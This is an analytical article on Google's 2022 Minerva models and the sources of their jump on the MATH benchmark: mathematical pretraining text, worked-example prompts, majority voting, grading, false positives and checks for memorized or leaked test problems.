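In June 2022, Lewkowycz and colleagues still listed 6.9% as the published record on MATH. Drori and colleagues gave 8.8% as the best earlier result on the six subjects they used, but by either figure, visible progress since March 2021 had been small.

The researchers who developed the new methods had tested them on problems outside MATH, so their results could not raise the record on that benchmark. Nye and colleagues used addition, polynomials and Python programs. Wei and colleagues used five sets of word problems, including GSM8K, as well as tests of common sense and symbol manipulation, and Wang and colleagues used a similar selection. Narang and Chowdhery announced no MATH score for PaLM either.

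Better models were already available. Drori and colleagues reported in their June revision that OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a newer version of GPT-3, solved 25.5% of the 90 questions without writing programs. Lewkowycz and colleagues then tested OpenAI's latest public model, which they call davinci-002, on MATH with four worked examples in the prompt. It scored 19.1%, nearly three times the published record and well above the 12.7% the Hypermind crowd had predicted for June. Anyone with access to OpenAI's service could have run that test before Google announced Minerva.

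### What was public in September 2021 and in May 2022

Some of the ideas behind these methods were older than the contest. Wei and colleagues trace written-out reasoning for word problems to Ling and colleagues in 2017. In 2020, Nichols and colleagues used a model to rank many possible continuations of a story, and in September 2021, Shen and colleagues posted a similar method for mathematics problems. OpenAI had described Codex in July 2021. A forecaster who knew this literature could have suspected that a large model would do better if it wrote out its working and made several attempts. But nobody had published evidence that this worked on competition mathematics, and the one direct test, with GPT-2, had given the opposite result. The GSM8K paper appeared only after entries closed.

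By the end of May 2022, forecasters had much stronger evidence. Published work had shown that eight worked examples more than doubled a large model's score on word problems, that voting improved it further, and that Codex could solve many MATH problems by writing programs. It was still unclear how much these methods would help on MATH without programs. GSM8K problems need only elementary arithmetic and a few steps, whereas a competition problem may need an idea that the model never produces, however many solutions it writes. Google's researchers had meanwhile been training PaLM further on mathematical web pages and scientific papers, but they did not publish that work until 30 June.

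## How Minerva was built and what it scored

On 30 June 2022 Google published a paper and a blog post about Minerva, a family of language models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Each was a PaLM model of the same size, trained further on mathematical text. The blog post, *Minerva* (Dyer and Gur-Ari, 2022), described a common belief that mathematical reasoning would need major advances in model design, access to tools such as a Python interpreter, or perhaps a new paradigm. Minerva kept PaLM's design and used no tools. Its use of worked examples and majority voting came from papers published in the preceding months, and Lewkowycz and colleagues considered the training text their main new contribution.

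### The training text

The researchers collected 38.5 billion tokens of technical text from two sources and mixed in a little of the general text used to train PaLM.

| Source | Tokens available | Share of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages containing mathematics | 17.5 billion | 47.5% |
| arXiv papers | 21.0 billion | 47.5% |
| General text from PaLM's training | over 100 billion | 5% |

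The general text was by far the largest source, but it supplied only 5% of the training tokens. It was probably included to keep the models from getting worse at ordinary language.

The papers came from a collection of two million posted up to February 2021. Authors on arXiv mostly write in LaTeX, a typesetting language that expresses formulas as plain text, which a language model can read. Lewkowycz and colleagues deleted the authors' comments, everything before the first section heading, and the bibliographies and appendices, then put the title and abstract back. They dropped papers that had no section headings, were longer than 75,000 tokens, or averaged more than 0.6 tokens per character, which happens when a text breaks up into unusually small pieces. This left 1.2 million papers, or 58 gigabytes.

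The web pages dated from January 2022 and came to 60 gigabytes after cleaning. They were harder to prepare because the usual ways of extracting text damage formulas.

### How the formulas survived

Standard programs for extracting prose from web pages can delete or corrupt formulas. Suppose a physics page contains the sentence "A body at rest has energy E = mc², where m is its mass." If the formula is inside a script that tells the browser how to draw it, the program deletes the script and leaves "A body at rest has energy, where m is its mass." If the exponent is an ordinary 2 inside a tag that raises it above the line, the program strips the tag and leaves E = mc2, which is a different formula. The text prepared for Minerva contained `E = mc^2`, where ^ marks the exponent.

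Lewkowycz and colleagues first selected web pages whose code contained either a tag from MathML, a format for formulas on the web, or a label left by MathJax, a program that displays formulas in browsers. About 80% of these pages also stored the formulas in LaTeX or a similar notation, hidden in the code. The researchers extracted that version and removed the duplicates around it. The remaining pages generally had their formulas only in MathML, which is much wordier, and the researchers discarded those formulas. They kept only documents in English.

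Without its formulas, a solution keeps words like "substituting" and "therefore" but loses the expressions they connect. A model trained on such text could learn how mathematicians write without learning how one line follows from another.

### Further training at three sizes

Minerva's further training used the same task as PaLM's original training, predicting the next token. It did not include fine-tuning on the 7,500 MATH training problems. The amount of text used in this further training varied greatly with model size.

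| Model | Further training | Passes over the web pages | Passes over the papers | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 164 billion tokens | 4.5 | 3.7 | 14 days |
| Minerva 62B | 109 billion tokens | 3.0 | 2.5 | 17 days |
| Minerva 540B | 26 billion tokens | 0.7 | 0.6 | 29 days |

Based on the token counts and the mixture, the smallest model went through the technical text about four times, while the largest did not get through it once. The largest model trained on 26 billion tokens, about 3% of the 780 billion that Google had used to train PaLM. Lewkowycz and colleagues describe it as highly undertrained compared with the other two. Its training still took about twice as much computation as the 62-billion-parameter model's, because each token requires more computation in a larger model. The training times understate this difference because Google used more hardware for the larger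 models.

### The prompt and the samples

Minerva received each MATH problem after the same prompt, which contained four problems from the training set with worked solutions. Three of them are to find the domain of a fraction with square roots, the determinant of a product of two matrices, and the ratio of two constants in a pair of equations. In the easiest, Terrell lifts two 20-pound weights 12 times and must find how many times to lift two 15-pound weights to reach the same total weight. The worked solution sets 30n equal to 480, which gives n = 16.

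Lewkowycz and colleagues did little tuning when choosing the examples for the prompt. They drew eight problems at random, excluded those with drawing code, and kept four with fairly short solutions so that the prompt and a test problem would usually fit together within 1,024 tokens. The models could write up to 512 tokens, about 25 times the limit in the GPT-3 tests of 2021, but had no calculator and could not run code.

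The models used greedy decoding for the single-answer scores. For majority voting, the 8B and 62B models generated 256 solutions to each problem, and the 540B model generated 64, a total of 320,000 for the 5,000 test problems. More solutions would probably have helped only slightly, since the researchers found that 64 gave 97% of the accuracy they could get from a much larger number.

Two settings controlled how much the sampled solutions varied. The first, a temperature of 0.6, favored likely tokens by raising each token's probability to the power 1/0.6 and rescaling the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%, they become about 66% and 34%. The second setting limited the choice to the most probable tokens that together account for 95% of the probability. Sampled solutions were less reliable on average than greedy ones. For the 62B model, a single sample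 was right 21.8% of the time, compared with 26.5% for greedy decoding, both measured with a stricter grading method.

### Grading the answers

Each worked example in the prompt ends with a line such as "The final answer is 16. I hope it is correct." The models copied this pattern, so a program could find the answer in the text. The program then removed units, currency signs, commas in large numbers and other formatting.

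To compare two expressions, the program subtracted the model's answer from the stored one and simplified the difference with SymPy, an algebra package for Python. If the result was zero, it counted the answer as correct. This let 1/√3 match √3/3, although the two look different as text. If SymPy needed more than five seconds, the program marked the answer as wrong.

The SymPy algebra check raised the 62B model's score with voting from 42.2% to 43.4%, and davinci-002's from 18.7% to 19.1%. It therefore explains very little of the gap between Minerva and the 6.9% that Hendrycks and colleagues measured in 2021 with their own shorter list of equivalent forms. The check ran only after the models had finished writing, so it didn't help them solve the problems.

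### Scores on MATH

| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Samples in the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B | 1.5% | – | – |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 25.4% | 256 |
| PaLM 62B | 4.4% | – | – |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6% | 43.4% | 256 |
| PaLM 540B | 8.8% | – | – |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% | 64 |
| OpenAI davinci-002 | 19.1% | – | – |
| Published record before Minerva (GPT-2) | 6.9% | – | – |

The 50.3% corresponds to about 2,515 of the 5,000 test problems. The standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, so chance in the selection of problems could hardly affect the comparison with earlier models. But the score is too close to 50% to establish that Minerva could solve more than half of all problems of this kind.

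Even the smallest Minerva, giving one answer per problem, scored above the 12.7% that the Hypermind crowd had predicted for June 2022. The largest reached 33.6% without voting, slightly above the crowd's median for June 2024. Minerva's best score fell between the 40% and 65% of the two lowest-scoring students tested in 2021. Lewkowycz and colleagues wrote that the model was still well below human performance.

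The researchers gave davinci-002 the same prompt as Minerva, set the temperature to 0.2 as OpenAI recommended, and did not report a majority-vote score. Its score fell between the single-answer scores of Minerva 8B and Minerva 62B.

### Other tests

The gains on other benchmarks varied widely. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, Minerva 540B scored 78.5% with voting, only four points above PaLM's 74.4%. PaLM also used worked examples and voting, so Minerva's technical training was the only major change. On the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%, Minerva scored 75.0%, up from a published 54.9%.

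The researchers also assembled a test called OCWCourses from material the Massachusetts Institute of Technology posts online. Its 272 undergraduate problems cover subjects such as solid-state chemistry, astronomy and special relativity. Minerva 540B solved 30.8% with voting, and davinci-002 solved 14.8% with single answers.

Minerva's exam results were mixed. On Poland's national mathematics exam of May 2022, the 540B model scored 65%. The 62B model scored 57%, which matched the average for Polish pupils in 2021. On the higher-tier GCSE paper of June 2019, which British pupils take at about 16, the 540B model earned 38 of the 46 points that remained after the researchers left out questions that depended on images. The full paper is worth 80 points. The researchers judged problems from India's engineering entrance exam to be beyond the model, but did not report a score.

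### Where the models went wrong

Lewkowycz and colleagues compared Minerva 8B with Minerva 62B to see what a larger model does better. They took the 216 problems on which both models had a fairly clear favorite answer (at least 15% of the votes) and only one model was right. The larger model was right on 201 of them and the smaller on 15. The researchers then read the smaller model's mistakes on the 201.

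| Type of mistake by Minerva 8B | Number |
|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning | 82 |
| Incorrect calculation | 70 |
| Misunderstood question | 22 |
| Incorrect fact | 16 |
| No working shown | 4 |
| Invented mathematical object | 4 |
| Other | 3 |

One problem was to find n given that √400 = √81 + √n. The 8B model removed all the root signs, wrote 400 = 81 + n and answered 319. The 62B model worked out the two known roots, got 20 = 9 + √n and correctly answered 121. Another problem was to find how many free throws Jenny made at her first practice, given that she made twice as many at each practice as at the one before and made 48 at the fifth. The 8B model halved 48 once and answered 24, but the correct answer is 3.

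The table covers only mistakes that the 62B model avoided, so it is better evidence of the benefit of size than of what was still too hard. The examples from the 540B model suggest that it also made fairly basic errors. In one GCSE question, Ed and Fay share £330 in the ratio 7 to 4, and Ed then gives Fay enough to make their amounts equal. The model correctly calculated that they had £210 and £120 but gave the whole difference, £90, as the answer. Transferring £90 would swap their amounts. The right answer, £45, came second in the vote.

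### Correct answers from faulty reasoning

MATH scores count only final answers, so Minerva could get credit for a correct answer with incomplete or incorrect reasoning, which Lewkowycz and colleagues call a false positive. To measure the false-positive rate, the share of correct answers with such reasoning, they read the 62B model's greedy solutions to a sample of 100 MATH problems, 20 from each difficulty level.

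| Difficulty level | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 5% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 3 | below 5% |
| 4 | 15% |
| 5 | 30% |
| Weighted average | 8% |

The 8% average is much closer to the rates for easy problems than to the 30% at level 5 because the model solved more of the easy ones. If the same 8% applied to the 540B model with voting, its score for correctly reasoned answers would be about 46% instead of 50.3%. Even if the rate were 30% at every level, its score would be 35%. Correct answers reached through faulty reasoning therefore cannot explain most of the jump from 6.9%, a score that also included some lucky answers.

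The individual rates are much less certain than they look in the table. Apart from the upper limits, they are all multiples of 5%, so each seems to be based on 20 correct answers. If so, the 30% at level 5 represents six false positives, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Finding none among 20 also does not show that the rate is below 5%, because even at a true rate of 14% there would be about a one-in-twenty chance of finding none. The evidence that harder problems produce more false positives is fairly good, but it does not establish an exact rate for any level.

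False positives matter more for pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled solutions has the right final answer, so one lucky answer is enough. With 256 samples, the 62B model reached 84.5% on this measure, almost twice its score with voting. The researchers read 25 solutions from problems for which exactly one sample had the right final answer. They estimated a false-positive rate of about 30%, although the three categories they list as false positives add up to 40%. After correcting for this, they put the share of problems with a properly reasoned solution above 68% in the main text and at 65% or more in the appendix.

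One of these solutions is to a problem in which Arnold waters his cactus every 9 days and feeds it every 60. He did both last Tuesday, and the task is to find the day of the week when he will next do both. The correct method uses the least common multiple, 180 days, which gives a Sunday. The model used 90 days, subtracted 7 for no clear reason, and also concluded Sunday, although 90 days after a Tuesday is a Monday. Because there are only seven possible answers, some of 256 attempts will be right by accident.

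Reading the solutions by hand is not fully reliable either. One problem asks for the product

sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) · sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4).

The model replaced the first factor with 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 and the second with 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and answered 0.09. Lewkowycz and colleagues classed this as sound reasoning with too little explanation. But both substitutions are false, since the factors are about 0.805 and 0.112. The answer is still correct because sin(x + y) · sin(x − y) always equals sin²x − sin²y, so this solution is another false positive. Reclassifying one solution in a sample of 25 changes the estimate by four percentage points.

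### Had Minerva seen the problems before?

A model could also write a flawless solution because it had seen the same problem in training, and some of the contest problems are available online. Recalling standard facts, such as that sin 30° is 1/2, is not cheating, and Lewkowycz and colleagues found that recalled values and identities were essential to Minerva's solutions. They checked in three ways whether Minerva had also memorized the test problems or their answers, using the 62B model each time.

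They first checked the training text for 100 problems the model had solved. They chose the ones on which its votes agreed most, because a memorized answer should come up repeatedly. They compared each problem and its solution with short passages from the mathematical web pages using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences two texts share. They then read the 250 highest-scoring passages, or 500 according to the appendix. Many were from homework-help sites, but none contained any of the 100 problems.

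If 3% or more of comparable problems had been in the text, a search of 100 would probably have found at least one, provided BLEU ranked it high enough for someone to read. The search could have missed a copy in very different words. In the main text, the researchers also describe searching only the web pages, not the much larger body of text on which Google first trained PaLM. However, PaLM 62B scored only 4.4% with the same prompt, so it could not have recited many answers before the extra training.

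For the second test, the researchers chose 20 problems at random from those the model had solved by voting, and changed either the wording slightly or the numbers. The model was not clearly more accurate on the originals. The researchers also rewrote the problems more thoroughly, with and without new numbers, and measured accuracy over 64 solutions to each version. The model did somewhat worse on these rewrites, but they did not take this as clear evidence of memorization because they could not be sure that the heavily rewritten problems were as difficult as the originals.

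Twenty problems are enough to detect widespread memorization but not a small amount. If the model had recalled the answers to half of the problems it solved, the chance of finding none of those in a random sample of 20 would be one in a million. If it had recalled 5%, the chance would be 36%.

For the third test, the researchers generated 256 solutions to every test problem and used BLEU scores to measure how similar each was to the official solution. Only 160 of the 5,000 problems, or 3.2%, had a correct solution scoring 80 or more, and these solutions tended to be short, which makes a close match more likely by chance. The researchers then removed all solutions above a given similarity and repeated the vote. Accuracy held up even when they kept only solutions that were quite different from the official ones.

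This test covers the whole benchmark, so sampling error is not a concern, but it detects only one kind of copying. A model would still pass if it had learned a different solution from a web forum, or had memorized the final answer and generated its own steps to reach it.

The Polish exam is a further check. Pupils sat it in May 2022, after Google had announced PaLM and four months after the date of the web pages, so its questions could not have been in the training text. The model must therefore have scored 65% by applying methods to questions it had not seen. The exam is easier than MATH, though, and its questions may resemble those of earlier years.

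Recalled answers very probably do not account for most of Minerva's score, but the evidence does not rule out that they added a few percentage points.

### Later studies of altered and leaked problems

When only the numbers in a problem change, the same method still works, so a model that has learned a stock procedure can solve the new version without recognizing when the procedure applies. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 18 later models, not including Minerva. Graduate students wrote two new versions of each of 279 level 5 problems from MATH. The simple version can be solved the same way as the original. The hard version looks almost the same but needs a different and more difficult method.

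In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten sitting around a table, and the probability that the three are in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a set order and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third, which reduces the probability to 1/36. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

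| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The hard versions would be harder for anyone, so the large drops on them do not measure memorization directly. To separate memorization from added difficulty, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to methods carried over from the original problem.

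The simple versions are closer to the test that Google ran on Minerva. On problems from the MATH training set, the accuracy of MetaMath-13B, a small model specialized in mathematics, fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% on the simple versions. On problems from the test set, it rose slightly, from 5.2% to 7.8%. One would expect this pattern from a model that had memorized its training problems. Most of the other models did about equally well on the original test problems and their simple versions. A few lost more than five points, but only 115 of the problems came from the test set, so five points is about six problems.

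An earlier test, Functional-MATH, turned MATH problems into templates with replaceable numbers. According to Huang and colleagues, models up to GPT-4 lost 58% to 80% of their accuracy on it. The newer models in their study showed no comparable loss on the simple versions, which the researchers took as a sign that models had become more robust.

The evidence of leaked test problems is more direct for Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cut off problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems, and asked models to continue the text. Given the first 60% of a problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, were 3.8% and 2.4%.

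One of the prompts was just "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B correctly filled in the rest of the question, about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7. Many different questions could start with those words, so the model must have seen this one.

Wu and colleagues ran the same test on problems published too recently to be in Qwen2.5's training data. On a May 2025 edition of the LiveMathBench benchmark, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% of them correctly. It completed 20% of the AIME problems from 2024 and none from 2025. The researchers suspect that the model's training text included copies of test sets, such as those on the code-sharing site GitHub, where people store benchmark problems with their solutions.

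These results are a reason to be cautious about MATH scores from later models, but they are not evidence about Minerva. Google collected Minerva's web pages only ten months after MATH was released, so copies of the dataset had had less time to spread, although the contest problems themselves had been public for much longer. Cutting problems short would have checked for memorized text more directly than any of the three checks Lewkowycz and colleagues used, but they did not report trying it.

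## Which ingredients produced the jump

The model, its training text, the prompt and the number of attempts per problem all changed between the March 2021 record and Minerva. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested PaLM 540B on MATH with the same four worked solutions in the prompt, and they scored Minerva both with one answer per problem and with a vote over several answers. PaLM's score and Minerva's single-answer score divide the rise from 6.9% to 50.3% into three steps.

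| Step | Accuracy | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-2 to PaLM 540B with worked solutions in the prompt | 6.9% to 8.8% | 1.9 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| Further training on mathematical text | 8.8% to 33.6% | 24.8 | 1.66 | 5.2 |
| Majority vote over 64 samples | 33.6% to 50.3% | 16.7 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| Whole rise | 6.9% to 50.3% | 43.4 | 2.61 | 13.7 |

The mathematical text accounts for 57% of the gain in points and 63% of the gain in log-odds, the largest share on both scales. Voting accounts for 38% of the points but only 27% of the log-odds. Doubling the odds adds 16.7 points for a model that starts at 33.6%, but would have added about 6 points for the GPT-2 that started at 6.9%.

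The 1.9-point gain from GPT-2 to PaLM is the hardest to interpret. PaLM 540B has 360 times as many parameters and wrote out its steps, but it wasn't fine-tuned on the MATH training problems or trained on AMPS, the exercise collection that helped GPT-2. Lacking that training probably lowered PaLM's score, so its size and written steps probably added more than 1.9 points.

### Why the order matters

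Each ingredient's share of the gain would have been different if the steps had been taken in another order. This is clearest for model size and mathematical text, because Google published all four scores needed: PaLM 8B solved 1.5% of the problems, PaLM 540B 8.8%, Minerva 8B 14.1% and Minerva 540B 33.6%. The steps from the lowest score to the highest can begin with either enlarging the model or adding the text.

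| Order | Size, points | Text, points | Size, log-odds | Text, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model first | 7.3 | 24.8 | 1.85 | 1.66 |
| Mathematical text first | 19.5 | 12.6 | 1.13 | 2.38 |

When gains are measured in points, the ingredient added last looks more important, because an improvement from a score near zero adds very few points. The ranking reverses in log-odds. Neither order of adding them is the correct one. The two ingredients worked together, and a statement such as "the text contributed 24.8 points" is true only of a 540-billion-parameter model that gives one answer per problem.

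Lewkowycz and colleagues did not publish a majority-vote score for PaLM on MATH, so it is unknown how much voting would have added before the mathematical training. The nearest substitute is in *LLaMA* (2023), which reports majority-vote scores for general-purpose models from Meta that had no extra training on mathematics. Another useful comparison is Llemma, an open model based on Minerva's training method. *Llemma* (Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) reports its results with the same prompt and sampling settings as Minerva.

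| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 2.9% | 6.9% | 2.5 |
| LLaMA 65B | 10.6% | 20.5% | 2.2 |
| Minerva 8B | 14.1% | 25.4% | 2.1 |
| Llemma 7B | 18.0% | 33.5% | 2.3 |
| Llemma 34B | 25.0% | 43.1% | 2.3 |
| Minerva 62B | 27.6% | 43.4% | 2.0 |
| Minerva 540B | 33.6% | 50.3% | 2.0 |

Voting adds between 4 and 18 points, but it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fairly steady factor of 2.0 to 2.5, with or without mathematical training. Multiplying PaLM 540B's odds by 2.2 to 2.5 gives a voted score of about 17% to 19%. If this estimate from other models is roughly right, voting on PaLM would have added 9 or 10 points, and the mathematical text would then have added more than 30. In log-odds, voting would add 0.8 to 0.9 and the text about 1.5, close to their shares in the original order.

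In April 2022, Google could probably have beaten the Hypermind crowd's forecast of 12.7% by running PaLM on MATH with worked examples in the prompt and taking a majority vote over its sampled answers.

### Written-out steps have no measured share

Every PaLM and Minerva score on MATH comes from a model that wrote out its working. Google published no scores for the same models answering directly, so the decomposition can't isolate the effect of chain-of-thought prompting. The 1.9 points include part of that effect. The 24.8 points may also include some of it, since a model trained on a lot of mathematics should write better steps. If voting depends on written steps, the 16.7 points from voting include some as well.

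There is a good argument that the gain from majority voting depends mostly on the model writing out its reasoning before it answers. Voting pools the different lines of reasoning that lead to the same answer. A model that answers immediately has none to pool, so a vote over many samples returns the answer to which it already gave the highest probability.

Voting could still correct one kind of error, in which greedy decoding misses the model's most likely answer. Suppose a model that answers immediately gives 7 a probability of 30%, gives 12 and 15 a probability of 20% each, and spreads the remaining 30% over answers that begin with other digits. Because PaLM writes numbers digit by digit, greedy decoding would choose 1 (40%) over 7 (30%) as the first digit and end up with 12 or 15, whereas voting would select 7. Such cases are unlikely to add anything near 16.7 points when answers are only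 a few tokens long.

The multiple-choice questions in the science and mathematics part of MMLU come close to testing this. In the standard version, Lewkowycz and colleagues took the option to which the model gave the highest probability. A vote over unlimited samples without written steps would pick the same option, so these scores in effect already include voting. In the other version, the model wrote out its reasoning first, and they took the most common choice among 16 samples.

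| Model | Most probable option, no written steps | Written steps and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 35.6% | 43.4% |
| Minerva 62B | 53.9% | 63.5% |
| Minerva 540B | 63.9% | 75.0% |

The written steps therefore added 8 to 11 points here, even compared with a method that had the full benefit of voting. The prompts also differed, and choosing among four options differs from producing an answer to a competition problem. But it is fair to credit the 16.7 points on MATH to voting and written steps jointly.

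How much a particular prompt helps also changes from one generation of models to the next. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Math Reasoning Tasks*, Seßler, Rong and colleagues (2024) compared seven prompting methods on four models and five mathematical datasets. The choice of method considerably affected the smaller models' performance, while large models such as GPT-4o did about as well with any of them. An analysis of a 2024 score would attribute less of it to the prompt than an analysis of a 2022 score would, even if writing out the steps mattered just as much.

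### Mathematical text against size

Minerva 8B scored 14.1% on MATH, beating PaLM 540B, which scored 8.8%. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) converted such comparisons into a compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to increase the original training computation to get the same improvement without the new technique. They estimated that training PaLM 540B took 67 times as much computation as training PaLM 8B, so they put the gain on MATH from training on mathematical text at more than 67. Counting the 164 billion tokens of further training that Minerva 8B received, which this figure leaves out, reduces the factor to a little over 50.

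Davidson and colleagues also tried to estimate the gain exactly by fitting a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of computation. They got a 1,700-fold gain for the text and a 1.2-million-fold gain for the text with voting, and said that some of their estimates seemed implausibly high. PaLM's accuracy on MATH rises by only about 4 points for each tenfold increase in computation, so the 12.6 points that the text gave the smallest model correspond to more than a thousandfold increase. Hendrycks and colleagues arrived at 10³⁵ parameters the same way, by extending a shallow line far beyond the models it was fitted to. The lower bound is much more trustworthy, because it comes from comparing two models that Google actually ran.

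Size also mattered. Increasing Minerva from 8 to 62 billion parameters raised its single-answer score by 13.5 points, from 14.1% to 27.6%. Increasing it to 540 billion added another 6.0 points, or 6.9 with voting. This looks like a sharp drop in the returns to size, but PaLM's gains in percentage points showed no such drop. Its score doubled from 4.4% to 8.8% between 62 and 540 billion parameters.

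The further training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 10.8 at 8B, by 8.3 at 62B and by 5.2 at 540B. A likely reason for the smaller gain at 540B is that this model trained on about a quarter as many tokens of mathematics as the 62B model. If its odds had also risen by a factor of 8.3, it would have scored about 44% with a single answer. Google published no run of the 540B model with that much mathematics, and the factor might have fallen anyway, since a stronger model has less to learn from the same text. Each larger model trained on less text, so the published scores are not enough to separate these explanations.

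### Practice on the test's own problems

Unlike the 2021 record holder, Minerva was not trained on the 7,500 MATH training problems. To test whether this training would have helped, Lewkowycz and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 8B and Minerva 8B on those problems in three ways: with no examples in the prompt, with the usual four, and with four drawn at random.

| Preparation | PaLM 8B | Minerva 8B |
|---|---|---|
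| Few-shot prompt, no fine-tuning | 1.5% | 14.1% |
| Fine-tuning without examples in the prompt | 5.6% | 13.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the usual four examples | 5.6% | 13.4% |
| Fine-tuning with four random examples | 4.4% | 12.9% |

Fine-tuning nearly quadrupled PaLM's score but did not improve Minerva's. Minerva's small declines are between one and two and a half standard errors, so they are weak evidence that fine-tuning hurt it. The researchers chose which fine-tuned version of PaLM to report by its accuracy on the test problems, which slightly overstates the benefit of fine-tuning, but PaLM still scored far below Minerva. They concluded that fine-tuning helps less when a model has already been trained on better and more varied text.

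Hendrycks and colleagues had fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on the same problems in 2021, and it also scored 5.6%. Google's model was similar in size and was fine-tuned a year later, but it had no advantage on competition problems until Google added the mathematical text.

The experiment covers only the smallest model and only 7,500 problems, and later work shows that the second limit matters a great deal. A table in a later revision of *WizardMath* (2023) lists six models that different groups made by fine-tuning the same 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 for mathematics. Their scores on MATH range from 12.9% to 50.6%. Because the base model is the same, the spread comes from the examples and the training method. The best of the six slightly exceeds Minerva 540B despite being far smaller, though some of that may reflect leaked test problems, as with other later models. Even so, the 2022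 result shows only that training on mathematical text helped more than training on a small set of exercises with one worked solution each.

*Qwen Technical Report* (2023), on Alibaba's first Qwen models, takes a similar position. It says that simply enlarging data and models is an inefficient way to improve mathematical ability. It also says that pretraining on mathematical text helps consistently, but judges fine-tuning on mathematical instructions to be more cost-effective. These conclusions come from a reading of earlier work, including the Minerva paper, so they add little independent evidence for the value of pretraining on mathematical text.

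### Why voting levels off

Accuracy with voting nearly leveled off at 64 samples on MATH and 16 on GSM8K, while pass@k kept rising, to 84.5% for the 62B model at 256 samples.

The two measures respond to different parts of the model's distribution of answers. If a model produces the right answer with probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in k samples is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each sample has a 1% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 47% with 64 samples and 92% with 256. But a majority vote will almost never choose a correct answer with a probability of 1% over a wrong one with 20%, however many samples the model writes. More samples only make it clearer which answer is most common. Once that is clear, the result stays the same, whether that answer is right or wrong.

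In an appendix, Lewkowycz and colleagues worked out roughly how large a lead must be for k samples to detect it. If the two most common answers have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the leader stands out with about 95% confidence when

p₁ − 2√(p₁(1 − p₁)/k) > p₂ + 2√(p₂(1 − p₂)/k).

The square roots are the sampling errors of the two vote shares. They are largest when both shares are near 50%, and in that case the smallest detectable lead is 25 percentage points with 64 samples and 12.5 with 256. Quadrupling the number of samples therefore settles only the closer contests, some of them in favor of the wrong answer.

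The 62B model's most common answer was right on 43.4% of the problems, and one of its five most common answers was right on 64.9%. For the 8B model, the figures were 25.4% and 47.6%. So on roughly a fifth of the test, each model gave the right answer fairly often but gave another answer more often. A better way of choosing among the top few answers could have raised the score considerably without changing the model, though some of the extra correct answers would have come from faulty reasoning.

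The model's probabilities were no use for choosing among its sampled solutions. Lewkowycz and colleagues tried log-likelihood reranking, which submits the sampled solution to which the model assigns the highest probability. The 62B model's scores, graded without the algebra check, were as follows.

| Method | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 21.8% |
| Sample with the highest log-likelihood | 23.8% |
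| Greedy decoding | 26.5% |
| Majority vote | 42.0% |

Reranking gained two points over a random sample but still fell short of greedy decoding, which generates only one solution. A solution's probability depends heavily on its wording and length, so a short, conventional solution with a mistake can be more probable than a longer, correct one. Voting ignores the wording. Wang and colleagues had found a similar result on GSM8K, where weighting votes by probability did not improve on counting them.

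The table also includes a single random sample as a possible baseline for voting, since the vote combines such samples. Voting added 20.2 points to this model's score over that baseline, compared with 15.5 over greedy decoding, the baseline used in the decomposition.

### Repeating the recipe in the open

Google did not release Minerva or its training text, so at first the only evidence for the largest item in the decomposition came from Google itself. Azerbayev and colleagues then repeated the procedure with public materials. They started from Code Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained on a further 500 billion tokens of code, and continued its training on 55 billion tokens of arXiv papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. They tested the result on MATH with Google's four-example prompt.

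| Size | Further training | Before | After | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 200 billion tokens | 4.5% | 18.0% | 4.7 |
| 34B | 50 billion tokens | 12.2% | 25.0% | 2.4 |

The gains of 13.5 and 12.8 points are close to the 12.6 that Google reported for its smallest model. A separate team, using different data and a different starting model, thus confirmed that continued pretraining on mathematics substantially raises MATH scores. As with Minerva, the larger model trained on less text and its odds of answering correctly rose by a smaller factor, so this replication also can't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text.

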